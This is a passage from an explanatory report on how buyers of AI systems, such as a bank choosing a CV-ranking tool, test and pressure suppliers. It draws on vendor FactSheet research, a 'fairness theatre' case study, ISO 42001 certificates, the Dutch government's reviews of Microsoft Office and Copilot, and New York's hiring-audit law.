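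A wider cap that covered those questions would remove useful pressure. A company can estimate a small supplier's emissions from industry averages, and the error will hardly affect its total. But the bank cannot use an average to find out whether this particular tool ranks women too low. A supplier's size is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. If each of the thirty-person firm's ten customers receives 5,000 applications a year, its tool ranks 50,000 people a year.

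Legislators would also need a standard to define the limit, as the voluntary standard does for sustainability, but the European standards on AI accuracy aren't finished. A limit set now might leave out results for separate groups, so suppliers could decline to provide the information that matters most to applicants. A right to decline would do little for a small supplier, since the bank can buy from a rival that answers.

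Some parts of the directive would suit AI better than the cap. A bank would have less reason to send 200 further questions to protect itself if collecting a fixed set of evidence counted as having done its part. When companies check their partners for human rights and environmental harm, legislators also want them to ask firms with fewer than 5,000 employees only for information they can't reasonably get elsewhere. Under a similar rule for AI, the bank would have to look up the supplier's certificates and published policies itself, but it could still ask for the results of the test on men and women.

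None of this would help the CV supplier in its dealings with the model developer, because a cap limits what large firms can ask of small ones. The supplier needs rules on the minimum a developer must give every business customer, such as notice before a model changes and the results of the developer's own bias tests. The AI Office could include both in the voluntary template for the agreements that become compulsory in December 2027.

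## Do the documents suppliers hand over show whether a system is safe?

The bank has to decide how much to believe the supplier's answers. The reply about a CV-ranking tool might contain test results that would put off a careful buyer, or several pages that could describe any product. Banks keep these replies private, so the best evidence of what suppliers write comes from American local governments, which collect suppliers' replies in a shared registry and have let researchers read them.

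### Good questions, thin answers

In 2023 companies were reluctant to tell the City of San José, California, how their AI products handled privacy and data, and officials elsewhere had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met that November, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, and in March 2024 the group launched publicly as the GovAI Coalition with a set of templates that any agency could use.

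One of these was a form for suppliers. The current version, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, asks how the supplier trained the system and what data it used for testing, as well as the system's "current level of performance", its biases and when it performs poorly. It also asks whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or its effects on different groups, and whether the buyer may read the study. The bank could copy most of these questions into its own questionnaire.

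In 2026 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere analysed 39 completed forms, each with 23 questions, and held 19 interviews with suppliers and officials, totalling about 20 hours. Two researchers scored the forms separately and then discussed their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-society group, on which 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial information and 3 meant substantive information. Ravit Dotan, a co-author, summarises the results in *New research*, on the newsletter techbetter.

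Suppliers did best at explaining their product's intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 got a 2 and 7 got a 3. One supplier wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying of what. When the coalition asked for their policies on responsible AI, many suppliers left the box blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

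No form got a 3 on testing. The researchers count 22 forms with the lowest score in their overview and 21 in their detailed discussion. The lower figure is probably right, because they break it down further and the overview seems to have reused the training-data count for testing. Either way, more than half the suppliers reported no performance results. Of the 21, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number for it.

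The remaining 18 forms contained results, but a buyer could rarely interpret them. Suppliers typically described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none reported a result on a public dataset. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If its system had answered 18 of 20 questions correctly, the true rate would probably lie between 70% and 97%. With 1,800 correct out of 2,000, it would probably lie between about 89% and 91%. Even then, a buyer would want to know whether the supplier's own staff had written the questions. Other suppliers gave business figures, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time staff spend writing reports, which doesn't measure how many mistakes the reports contain.

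### Why suppliers disclosed so little

Many suppliers treated the form as advertising. The coalition makes completed forms public and searchable, so a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product, and one supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some officials encouraged this. One said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product would solve their problem.

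The same publicity made suppliers careful about what they disclosed. US freedom-of-information laws let anyone request many government documents, so suppliers assumed that whatever they wrote to an agency could reach a competitor. Small firms without a legal department worried most about this. Suppliers saw details such as how they instruct or fine-tune a model as their main advantage over rivals.

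Other suppliers couldn't answer, often because they build on another company's model and don't know what data that company used, as with the CV supplier. Several suppliers stressed that they only integrate other people's models, or that performance depends on how the customer uses the product. One proposed solution was a list of common models to tick, since "everyone is using GPT".

Suppliers faced no penalty for vague answers. The coalition's reviewers checked whether a form was complete, so an answer of "high accuracy" passed as easily as a table of results. Officials and suppliers both admitted that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. Suppose the supplier of the biased CV tool reports that the tool finds 60% of suitable men and 42% of suitable women, while a rival whose tool has the same fault writes that it is fair and accurate. Unless the buyer marks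 the rival down for giving no figures, the honest supplier is more likely to lose the sale.

The researchers think buyers should treat the form as the start of a conversation. For example, one supplier wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". This is weak evidence, but an official could ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the system. One official described a supplier that answered imperfectly but openly, because it trusted that the questions weren't a trap. In techbetter, Dotan advises agencies to judge a form by whether it is informative enough to start such a discussion, and suppliers to stop filling it in like a product brochure. The researchers also recommend that the coalition not award its planned quality badge based on the forms alone. Agencies could add independent audits or pilots, and tell each other how past purchases turned out.

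This is sensible advice for a city that has time to talk to its suppliers. A bank with hundreds of suppliers may file the completed questionnaire without following up, leaving it with only the vague answer. The conversation also has to happen before the bank signs, while the supplier could still lose the sale.

The suppliers in the study were mostly small, sold to American public bodies and filled in the form voluntarily, with no pending law behind the questions. Suppliers that join such a coalition are probably more willing to disclose than average, but a bank's questionnaire is confidential, which removes one reason for suppliers to hold back. The scores measure only what suppliers wrote, so a firm that left a box empty may still have tested its product thoroughly. The researchers leave open whether mandatory disclosure, as under the EU AI Act, would produce better answers.

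### When the numbers look fair

A supplier's figures can show equal treatment even when the system has become worse for the people it ranks. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) show in *Fairness Theatre* how this can happen when a buyer tries to correct a system whose internals it can't access.

The case study covers a publicly funded college in Ontario, Canada, that uses an early warning system to predict which new students are unlikely to finish, so that advisers can contact them. The college had bought a platform that selects and builds the prediction model automatically. Staff could supply new kinds of data, but they couldn't adjust the chosen model and saw little of how the platform prepared the data.

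McConvey and colleagues couldn't experiment on the live system, so they built a replica of the same general type from the college's records of 168,550 students, setting aside 42,138 of them for the final tests. They treated the replica as if they couldn't open it, and tried six published methods for making predictions fairer without changing the model. Most need only each student's predicted chance of success and group, plus past outcomes during setup.

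A system like this can flag a student who would have finished anyway, which takes up an adviser's time and may make the student feel unwelcome. It can also miss a struggling student, who then hears from nobody. Before any of the six corrections, the replica predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. It missed 56% of the international students who did not finish and 44% of the domestic ones.

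The table shows four of the attempts. The gap in the first row is the difference between the shares of successful women and successful men whom the system had predicted would succeed. In the other rows, it is the difference between the shares of all international and all domestic students whom the system predicted would succeed.

| Method | Predictions changed | Gap before and after | Cost to students |
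|---|---|---|---|
| Change selected predictions until the system recognises successful women and men equally often | 4,842 | 3.5 points → 0.3 | Struggling students missed: women 56% → 84%, men 41% → 73% |
| Favour the smaller group in borderline cases | 1,141 | 16.0 → 20.8 | More domestic students flagged, although the system already flagged them more often |
| Favour the smaller group with the help of a stand-in model | 706 | 16.0 → 20.0 | Struggling international students missed: 56% → 77% |
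| Set a separate cut-off for each group, aiming to predict success for half of each | 15,485 | 16.0 → 3.4 | Over half of all students flagged, including half of the international students who went on to finish |

The remaining two methods had very little effect. One tuned a single cut-off for everybody and left most gaps almost as they were. The other fitted a separate correction for each group, which changed 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency. McConvey and colleagues had also planned to test a seventh method, but it was designed for exactly two groups and would have needed months of computing time on the college's data.

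The method gave women and men who will finish nearly the same chance of a correct prediction, 99.8% and 99.5%, by predicting success for almost everybody. Most struggling students therefore disappeared from the advisers' lists, yet the first row of the college's dashboard would look like a success. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases like this, where the metrics improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

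The methods in the middle two rows failed because the researchers' implementations assumed that the smaller group must be the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already gave them the more favourable predictions. In the third row, all 706 changes went to international students, and the published rates imply that about 580 of those students did not finish.

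McConvey and colleagues reran both methods, favouring the group with the lower rate of predicted success. The borderline method narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but it missed 50% of struggling domestic students instead of 44%. The method with the stand-in model changed nothing, because it only makes corrections for a minority. A college that bought either method ready-made would probably not know about this assumption.

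Some of the conflict between fairness measures is unavoidable. Suppose 10 out of 100 students in one group will drop out, and 40 out of 100 in another. If the system flags 25 students in each group to treat them equally, it must wrongly flag at least 15 in the first group and miss at least 15 who will drop out in the second. Somebody has to decide which error matters more, and a supplier that reports a single fairness figure has made that decision without telling the buyer.

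The buyer in this study could change the cut-off, override some predictions and hire more advisers, but it could not change which facts about students the model used, what data it learned from or what counted as success. The definition of success matters a great deal because the college puts students who transferred elsewhere or ran out of money in the same category as those who failed. The buyer's adjustments leave all of these choices in place. To address them, McConvey and colleagues want contracts to require information about training data, regular audits, remedies when gaps exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained. They also point to earlier research in which audit rights achieved little because the systems were complex and suppliers cooperated poorly.

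The exact percentages come from a replica of one college's system. McConvey and colleagues could not check its predictions against the live system's, and their records had no usable data on race or disability. The college also ran support programmes throughout, so some students may have finished only because they got help. Buyers elsewhere should still be in the same position. The bank could likewise adjust the CV tool's rankings afterwards, for example by lowering the cut-off for women, though discrimination law might not allow it. This would help applicants the tool had scored just below the cut-off, but not the strong ones it had wrongly placed near the bottom.

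### What a useful answer contains

The Ontario results point to a weakness in the bank's own contract. The contract's yearly test uses only CVs that recruiters have judged suitable, and the tool passes if it shortlists at least 55% of the men and at least 55% of the women. A tool that shortlisted every applicant would pass, so the bank also needs to know how many unsuitable applicants the tool shortlists.

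A useful answer tells the buyer what data the supplier tested the system on, what it measured, the results, and when the system fails. An older version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, includes a sample answer from an invented company whose software recognises sounds in audio clips. The sample names the dataset, gives values for three measures, and says that the software makes mistakes on noisy clips and on clips with more than two kinds of sound. It also says that most of the training clips were voices and music, and that nobody has checked whether this causes bias.

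The sample shows how much a system's score depends on the measure. The software scores 0.968 on one measure and 0.357 on another, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher figure is the chance that a clip containing a certain sound ranks above a clip without it. The lower one reflects how many of the top-ranked clips contain the sound. If 10 clips out of 10,000 contain a barking dog, a score of 0.968 still means that, on average, about 320 clips without a dog rank above each clip with one. Someone who listens only to the top twenty might hear no dogs. A recruiter who sees only the tool's top twenty applicants could likewise miss the suitable ones, so the bank should ask for results for the top-ranked applicants.

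One supplier in the FactSheet study wrote that its chatbot "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback". The supplier of the CV tool could easily write the same sort of thing:

> Our tool ranks candidates with high accuracy, as internal tests and customer feedback confirm. We take fairness seriously and monitor for bias.

With invented figures, a useful answer to the same question might read:

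> In October 2026 we tested version 4.2 on 2,000 CVs for office jobs in Germany and Ireland. Three outside recruiters, who did not see the applicants' names, judged 1,000 of them suitable and 1,000 unsuitable. Half of each set came from women. The tool shortlisted 295 of the 500 suitable men and 280 of the 500 suitable women, along with 60 unsuitable men and 55 unsuitable women. It does worse with foreign degrees, shortlisting only 38 of the 90 suitable applicants who had one. We have not tested it for manual jobs or on CVs in languages other than English and German. We had too few applicants over 60 to give a result for them. We will repeat the test whenever we change the underlying model.

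The bank can act on this information. The tool finds 59% of suitable men and 56% of suitable women, but with 500 CVs from each, a gap of three points could easily be chance. The true gap probably lies between nine points in favour of men and three in favour of women. The tool finds only 42% of suitable applicants with foreign degrees, so the bank might have its recruiters read those applications themselves, or refuse to buy until the supplier has fixed the problem. The bank also knows that the test doesn't cover warehouse staff, which matters if it hires them.

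Declining to give a result for applicants over 60 is also useful, because percentages for tiny groups mislead. The Ontario test set had only 42 students whom the college had not recorded as male or female. The published percentages imply that 18 of these students succeeded and that the replica recognised 12 of them (67%). Three of the six corrections raised the figure to 72%, a difference of only one student.

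Once an answer is this specific, the buyer can turn it into a contract term. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose that public buyers turn a principle into a requirement, then into a clause that somebody can check. They distinguish minimum requirements, criteria for comparing bids and conditions the system must meet before the buyer accepts it. For the CV tool, the bank could insist that recruiters can always overrule the ranking, prefer the bidder that misses fewer suitable applicants, and accept delivery only after the tool has repeated its results on the bank's own applications. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave testing it for later.

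A detailed answer can still be wrong or selective. The supplier chose the CVs, and it may have run several tests and reported the best. The bank can find that out only by running its own tests on the tool, but with a detailed answer it at least knows which test to repeat.

### What a certificate attests

Some suppliers will offer a certificate instead of test results. Local governments often treat certificates as a rough sign that a supplier is well run, according to the FactSheet research. But no comparable scheme covers bias or how well a model suits a particular task, so governments depend on what suppliers choose to write about these. The AI certificate a bank is most likely to see is for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

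DQS, which sells certification, says an accredited body audits the management system in two stages, issues the certificate if the organisation meets the requirements, and carries out periodic checks afterwards. A certificate is therefore evidence that an independent body has examined how the supplier manages its AI work.

Suppose the CV supplier's procedures require a yearly bias test and a manager to decide what to do about the result. The supplier runs the test and records that the tool finds 60% of suitable men and 42% of suitable women, and the manager accepts the gap because no customer has complained. The supplier has followed its procedures. An auditor might question the manager's decision, but the standard sets no minimum share of suitable women that a recruitment tool must find, so the supplier could keep its certificate and go on selling the biased tool.

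EU officials have made a similar objection. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, argued in 2024 that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to individuals. For a bank, for example, rejecting an applicant is a risk mainly if she sues or complains publicly. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. Even BSI, which sells certification to the standard, tells customers that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

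The certificate may also cover less than the buyer assumes. The certified organisation can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, so the bank should check that it includes the team that builds the CV tool. AWS explains that its own certificate covers its management process for a listed set of services and that customers don't become certified by using them, so a supplier can't use AWS's certificate as its own for a tool it runs on AWS's computers.

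A certificate is most useful to a buyer who asks for the records behind it. A supplier with a working management system should be able to produce the latest bias test for the tool being sold and name whoever decided what to do about the result.

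## When does buyer pressure change the product itself?

A buyer who reads a supplier's test records still depends on the tests the supplier chose to run. The Dutch government went further with Microsoft. It had Microsoft's software tested, told the company what was wrong, negotiated changes and tested again. It published much of this work, so outsiders can see what the pressure achieved and where it failed.

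### Microsoft Office

The Dutch central government deals with Microsoft through one office, Strategic Vendor Management (SLM Rijk), in the Ministry of Justice and Security. In 2018 this office had the consultancy Privacy Company carry out a data protection impact assessment, the study of risks to individuals that GDPR requires before an organisation uses personal data in a risky way. The assessment covered diagnostic data, which record how people use the software rather than what they write.

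The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2019) reported the result to parliament. Office ProPlus, the version installed on computers, collected diagnostic data about each user and stored them in a US database, which broke GDPR. Users and system administrators didn't know about it and couldn't stop it, according to Privacy Company's *Microsoft improves privacy terms for Office for all organisations* (2019).

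On 26 October 2018 Microsoft agreed to change its products so that government bodies could use them lawfully. In late April 2019 it delivered a new version that let administrators see what data the software was sending and cut it to a minimum. The government tested this version and approved it. In May the two sides added contract terms that let Microsoft use personal data for only three purposes. The terms also banned profiling, advertising and market research unless the state gave written instructions, and provided for yearly audits with a published summary.

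Microsoft and the ministry both attribute the changes to the customer. Microsoft (2019) credited its discussions with the ministry and other customers for new privacy tools and specific changes to Office. The government had 300,000 workstations, and its ministries would have broken the law by using the software as it was. The government could not easily have abandoned Office, since support for older versions was about to end and ministers wanted current versions for security. But it could withhold approval of the new version, which was probably enough to get the changes made.

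Other customers got part of the benefit without asking. Microsoft made the product changes for all its enterprise customers worldwide, presumably because one version is cheaper to maintain than two. The contract terms covered only Dutch government bodies, but in November 2019 Microsoft announced that it would offer terms based on them to every commercial customer from early 2020 (*Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers*).

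The worldwide terms were similar, but they made Microsoft a controller for some purposes of its own, such as account management and financial reporting. Under the Dutch terms, it acts only as a processor, which follows its customer's instructions. Microsoft said the only substantive differences came from requests specific to the ministry. New customers received the worldwide terms automatically, while those with existing contracts had to negotiate an amendment.

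The repeat tests found problems that the agreement had not solved. In mid-2019 Privacy Company confirmed that Microsoft had dealt with all eight risks in the desktop version, but an assessment published that July found that Microsoft had not made the same changes to the browser version and mobile apps. Microsoft had mistakenly believed that the new terms did not cover all the data from the apps. A ministry that relied on the contract alone would probably have assumed that its staff's phones were covered.

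A year later, Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (2020) still found six high risks in the browser and mobile versions of Office 365. The browser version sent personal data to two American companies that were not bound to follow the customer's instructions. For the mobile apps, Microsoft allowed itself to use data for all 17 purposes in its general privacy statement. Microsoft then promised measures that would fix all six risks if carried out.

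GDPR had applied for five months when Microsoft agreed to the first changes, so the case shows what a large buyer can achieve with a law already in force, not with a pending one. In April 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor announced an investigation of Microsoft's terms, citing the Dutch assessments. The investigation came too late to explain the product changes, but it may have encouraged Microsoft to improve its terms worldwide.

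### Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2024 the same office commissioned an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts and summarises text in programs such as Word and Outlook. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government departments dated 18 December, reported that Copilot posed four high risks, mainly because Microsoft did not explain clearly enough what it did with personal data. Microsoft had made no concrete commitments despite repeated contact, so the office concluded that departments could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law.

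It did allow limited pilots to continue if they avoided uses that the AI Act bans or classes as high-risk. The bans would not apply for another six weeks, and the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment now start three years after the memo. A large buyer had therefore included a pending rule in its instructions, but those instructions limited how departments used the product and placed no requirements on Microsoft.

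The office also began a second assessment, which the AI Act did not require, of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy. It wanted to gain experience with the method, but the method proved poorly suited to a general-purpose assistant, so the office paused the work and sought guidance from regulators, including the EU's AI Office. This left it with specific faults to raise with Microsoft under GDPR, but no comparable list for the wider rights that the AI Act is also meant to protect.

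SURF, which buys technology for Dutch universities and schools, also advised its members against Copilot. The trade publication Computable reported that SURF offered to withdraw that advice if Microsoft reduced the four risks. Microsoft then wrote to the ministry's office with commitments on each concern, due by 4 April 2025. Privacy Company reassessed the education version in September 2025. The table compares Microsoft's commitments with the results, which come from Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) and PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025).

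| Concern (all rated high in 2024) | What Microsoft promised | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How long Microsoft keeps diagnostic data | No more than 18 months, except for security or legal reasons | Medium, because the assessors still found 18 months excessive |
| Replies to people who ask what data Microsoft holds on them | A reading guide and work on a better format | Low |
| Which data the service collects, and why | More detailed categories, purposes and retention times | Low |
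| Wrong personal data in Copilot's answers | To discuss an industry standard and look into ways for customers to check accuracy | Medium, with changes to the user interface promised but not yet made |

Microsoft could meet most of its promises about data with a new policy or better documents. Its promises about accuracy, which depends on how the AI behaves, were mainly to talk and investigate. Jet de Ranitz, who led its Dutch public sector business, wrote in *Microsoft Update* that the company had met its commitments early. She cited its ISO 42001 certificate as evidence of its investment in accuracy, but the certificate doesn't measure how often a product is wrong.

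Among other errors, the testers had found that Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but the same source reference. One such answer proves that a fault exists, but to learn whether Copilot had improved, buyers would need to ask it the same questions after each update and count the mistakes. SURF instead asked institutions to forward complaints about inaccurate personal data, which would miss any error that nobody noticed.

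Microsoft made one change to the assistant's behaviour, adding a filter meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on workplace messages. Microsoft says it developed the filter in discussion with works councils around the world. Customers could not adjust or disable it, and Microsoft had published only four sentences about its purpose. The assessors couldn't tell what the filter removed, so they treated it as part of the accuracy problem.

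SURF dropped its general advice against Copilot in September 2025 but recommended caution. Privacy Company warned that the two medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little. Kimmijser reported for Microsoft, in a 27 May 2026 update to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, that the latest reassessment had left the advice and both medium ratings unchanged. The ratings therefore improved during the nine months when buyers were advising against the product, but the two hardest problems stayed at medium over the next eight. Microsoft may have had less to gain from further fixes once the advice against Copilot was gone, though inaccurate answers are also harder to fix than a retention policy.

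The same approach has worked on other suppliers. The ministry's first assessment of Google's office software found ten high risks, according to Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden*. Google agreed to act as a processor and to accept stronger audit rights. The software passed in mid-2024, and the government approved Google's cloud service in July 2026. The approval depends on recommended settings that are often not the default, so a customer who keeps the defaults may not get the protection the government negotiated.

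A third case is still open. Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reported in July 2026 that SURF had found 14 high risks in AFAS's personnel and payroll software. AFAS promised fixes by the end of the year, and SURF plans to check them in early 2027. Institutions may keep using the software in the meantime, so AFAS is under less immediate pressure than Microsoft was over Copilot.

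### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City tried to make every employer do some of this checking. Local Law 144 of 2021 took effect on 1 January 2023, and enforcement began on 5 July, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

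*Null Compliance* (2024) explains that most employers rent these tools. The city has no authority over developers based elsewhere, so pressure on them had to come from their customers.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. Suppose the CV-ranking tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants. The impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. US agencies commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue.

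For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in the first months of enforcement. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. A tool is covered if, for example, its score counts for more than any other criterion, so if two companies used the same product, the one that said its recruiters gave the score less weight would need no audit.

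There could be other reasons for the missing reports. Some employers may have used no such tool, never heard of the law, or still been looking for an auditor. Others may have had an audit and not published it. The maximum fine is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more, so an employer with a bad result had a financial reason to hide it. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers published only favourable results.

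Later audits had the same problems. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. These covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software.

Even the audits that researchers found could mislead a buyer, because many lacked information on some applicants' sex or race, and the missing information can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the tool advanced 52 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.74.

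For tools that score applicants, the law's measure is the share of each group that scores above the median. That share could be the same for women and men even if nearly all of the top twenty applicants were men.

New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, which called enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to start investigations, but 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached it.

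The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper now advises employers not to assume that a vendor-supplied audit meets the law. Customers could have asked their suppliers about this in 2023, but a law firm has more reason to recommend asking once fines look likely. We still don't know whether the law has made any hiring tool fairer, because the published audits can't show how much discrimination there was before or how much went unreported.

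### Promises that firms kept

A company can easily sign a promise about bias or pollution. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep such promises. They followed US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law, from 1993 to 2003. Some sites had formally committed to policing themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for firms that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

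Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments when the regulator watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor compliance record were also much less likely to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

The result about threats complicates the case for customer pressure. A supplier that signs a bias clause only to avoid losing the bank's business resembles a factory that made its commitment under threat. If the comparison holds, the bank can expect less from that signature than from one by a supplier that was already testing its tool. The suppliers with the weakest testing would be the least likely to keep the promise, so the bank should check them most often. But the study offers only indirect evidence about procurement,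 because its threats came from a regulator, the law already applied, and no customers were involved.

### What defence suppliers reported

The US Department of Defense could refuse contracts, but for several years it mostly took its suppliers' word on cybersecurity. Suppliers that held sensitive but unclassified military information had to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017. From 30 November 2020, new contracts also required them to have scored themselves from −203 to 110 and entered the score in a government database.

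The requirement passed down the supply chain. A main contractor could not give a subcontract involving such information to a firm that had not scored itself within the previous three years. Main contractors could not look up a subcontractor's self-assessed score in the database, so they had to ask the subcontractor for it.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a security score of 104, close to the maximum, in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. The company didn't correct the score in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the resulting case, according to the US Justice Department. One company that was caught can't show how common false scores were, but the case does show that a buyer with a score from every supplier may know very little about their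 security.

The department decided to require outside assessment for much of this work. It began to phase certification into contracts on 10 November 2025, at first relying mostly on self-assessment, and scheduled the wider use of outside assessors to begin a year later. Main contractors had reason to ask for certificates before then, because an assessment takes months to prepare for and they would have to replace any subcontractor that lacked the required certificate. A certificate obtained early would be much better evidence than a self-reported score, because an outside assessor would have checked the security measures.

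### Conditions that recur

In the cases where a product demonstrably improved, someone other than the supplier tested it and later retested it, the supplier stood to lose something, and the buyer could rely on a law that already applied.

| Case | Who tested | Could the buyer refuse? | Repeat test | Regulator behind the demand | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Office | The buyer's consultant | Partly; it could withhold approval | Yes | Yes, under GDPR | Settings, data collection and contract terms |
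| Copilot | The buyers' consultant | Yes | Yes | Yes, under GDPR | Documents, retention policy and a filter; accuracy still a concern |
| New York hiring tools | An auditor, often with incomplete data | Yes, but the law gave little reason to | Yearly on paper | Weak | Unknown |
| Clean Air Act sites | Government inspectors | No buyer involved | Yes | Strong in some places | Better compliance where surveillance was heavy |
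| MORSECORP | The supplier, then its own consultant | Yes | Not by the buyer | Yes, but late | The reported score |

The need for an independent test has the broadest support. Local governments' forms and the defence scores both show how little suppliers may reveal when they describe themselves. But the New York audits show that even independent auditors could miss the bias that mattered, because the law specified what to measure and the data were incomplete. Microsoft could act on the Dutch findings because they identified specific faults, such as a missing setting for administrators.

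Almost all the evidence that a buyer's power to refuse matters comes from the Dutch public sector. Departments there could refuse Copilot more easily than Office because they did not yet depend on Copilot and could wait. The bank is in the same position with the CV tool, but only until its recruiters start to rely on it.

The evidence for repeating the test also comes from the Dutch cases, where later tests showed that Microsoft had fixed Office on computers but not on phones. Vendors returned to websites after GDPR's enforcement date, which is related evidence that improvements can fade, but the researchers who found this weren't the websites' customers and couldn't make them act.

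The Dutch negotiations and the results for industrial sites are different kinds of evidence that a credible regulator matters, and New York shows what can happen without one. We can't tell from the Dutch cases how much each condition contributed, because all of them were present at once. The buyer was also enormous, and nobody has published a comparable case in which a company the size of the bank used a pending rule to make a supplier improve an AI system.

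Smaller buyers might get some of the Dutch government's advantages by acting together. Privacy Company advised companies outside the government contract to approach Microsoft through an industry organisation. The CV tool's ten customers could pay for one shared test. If it cost €30,000, each would pay €3,000, and the supplier would get one list of faults instead of ten questionnaires. All ten would also have the same reason to delay renewing their contracts until the tool passed.
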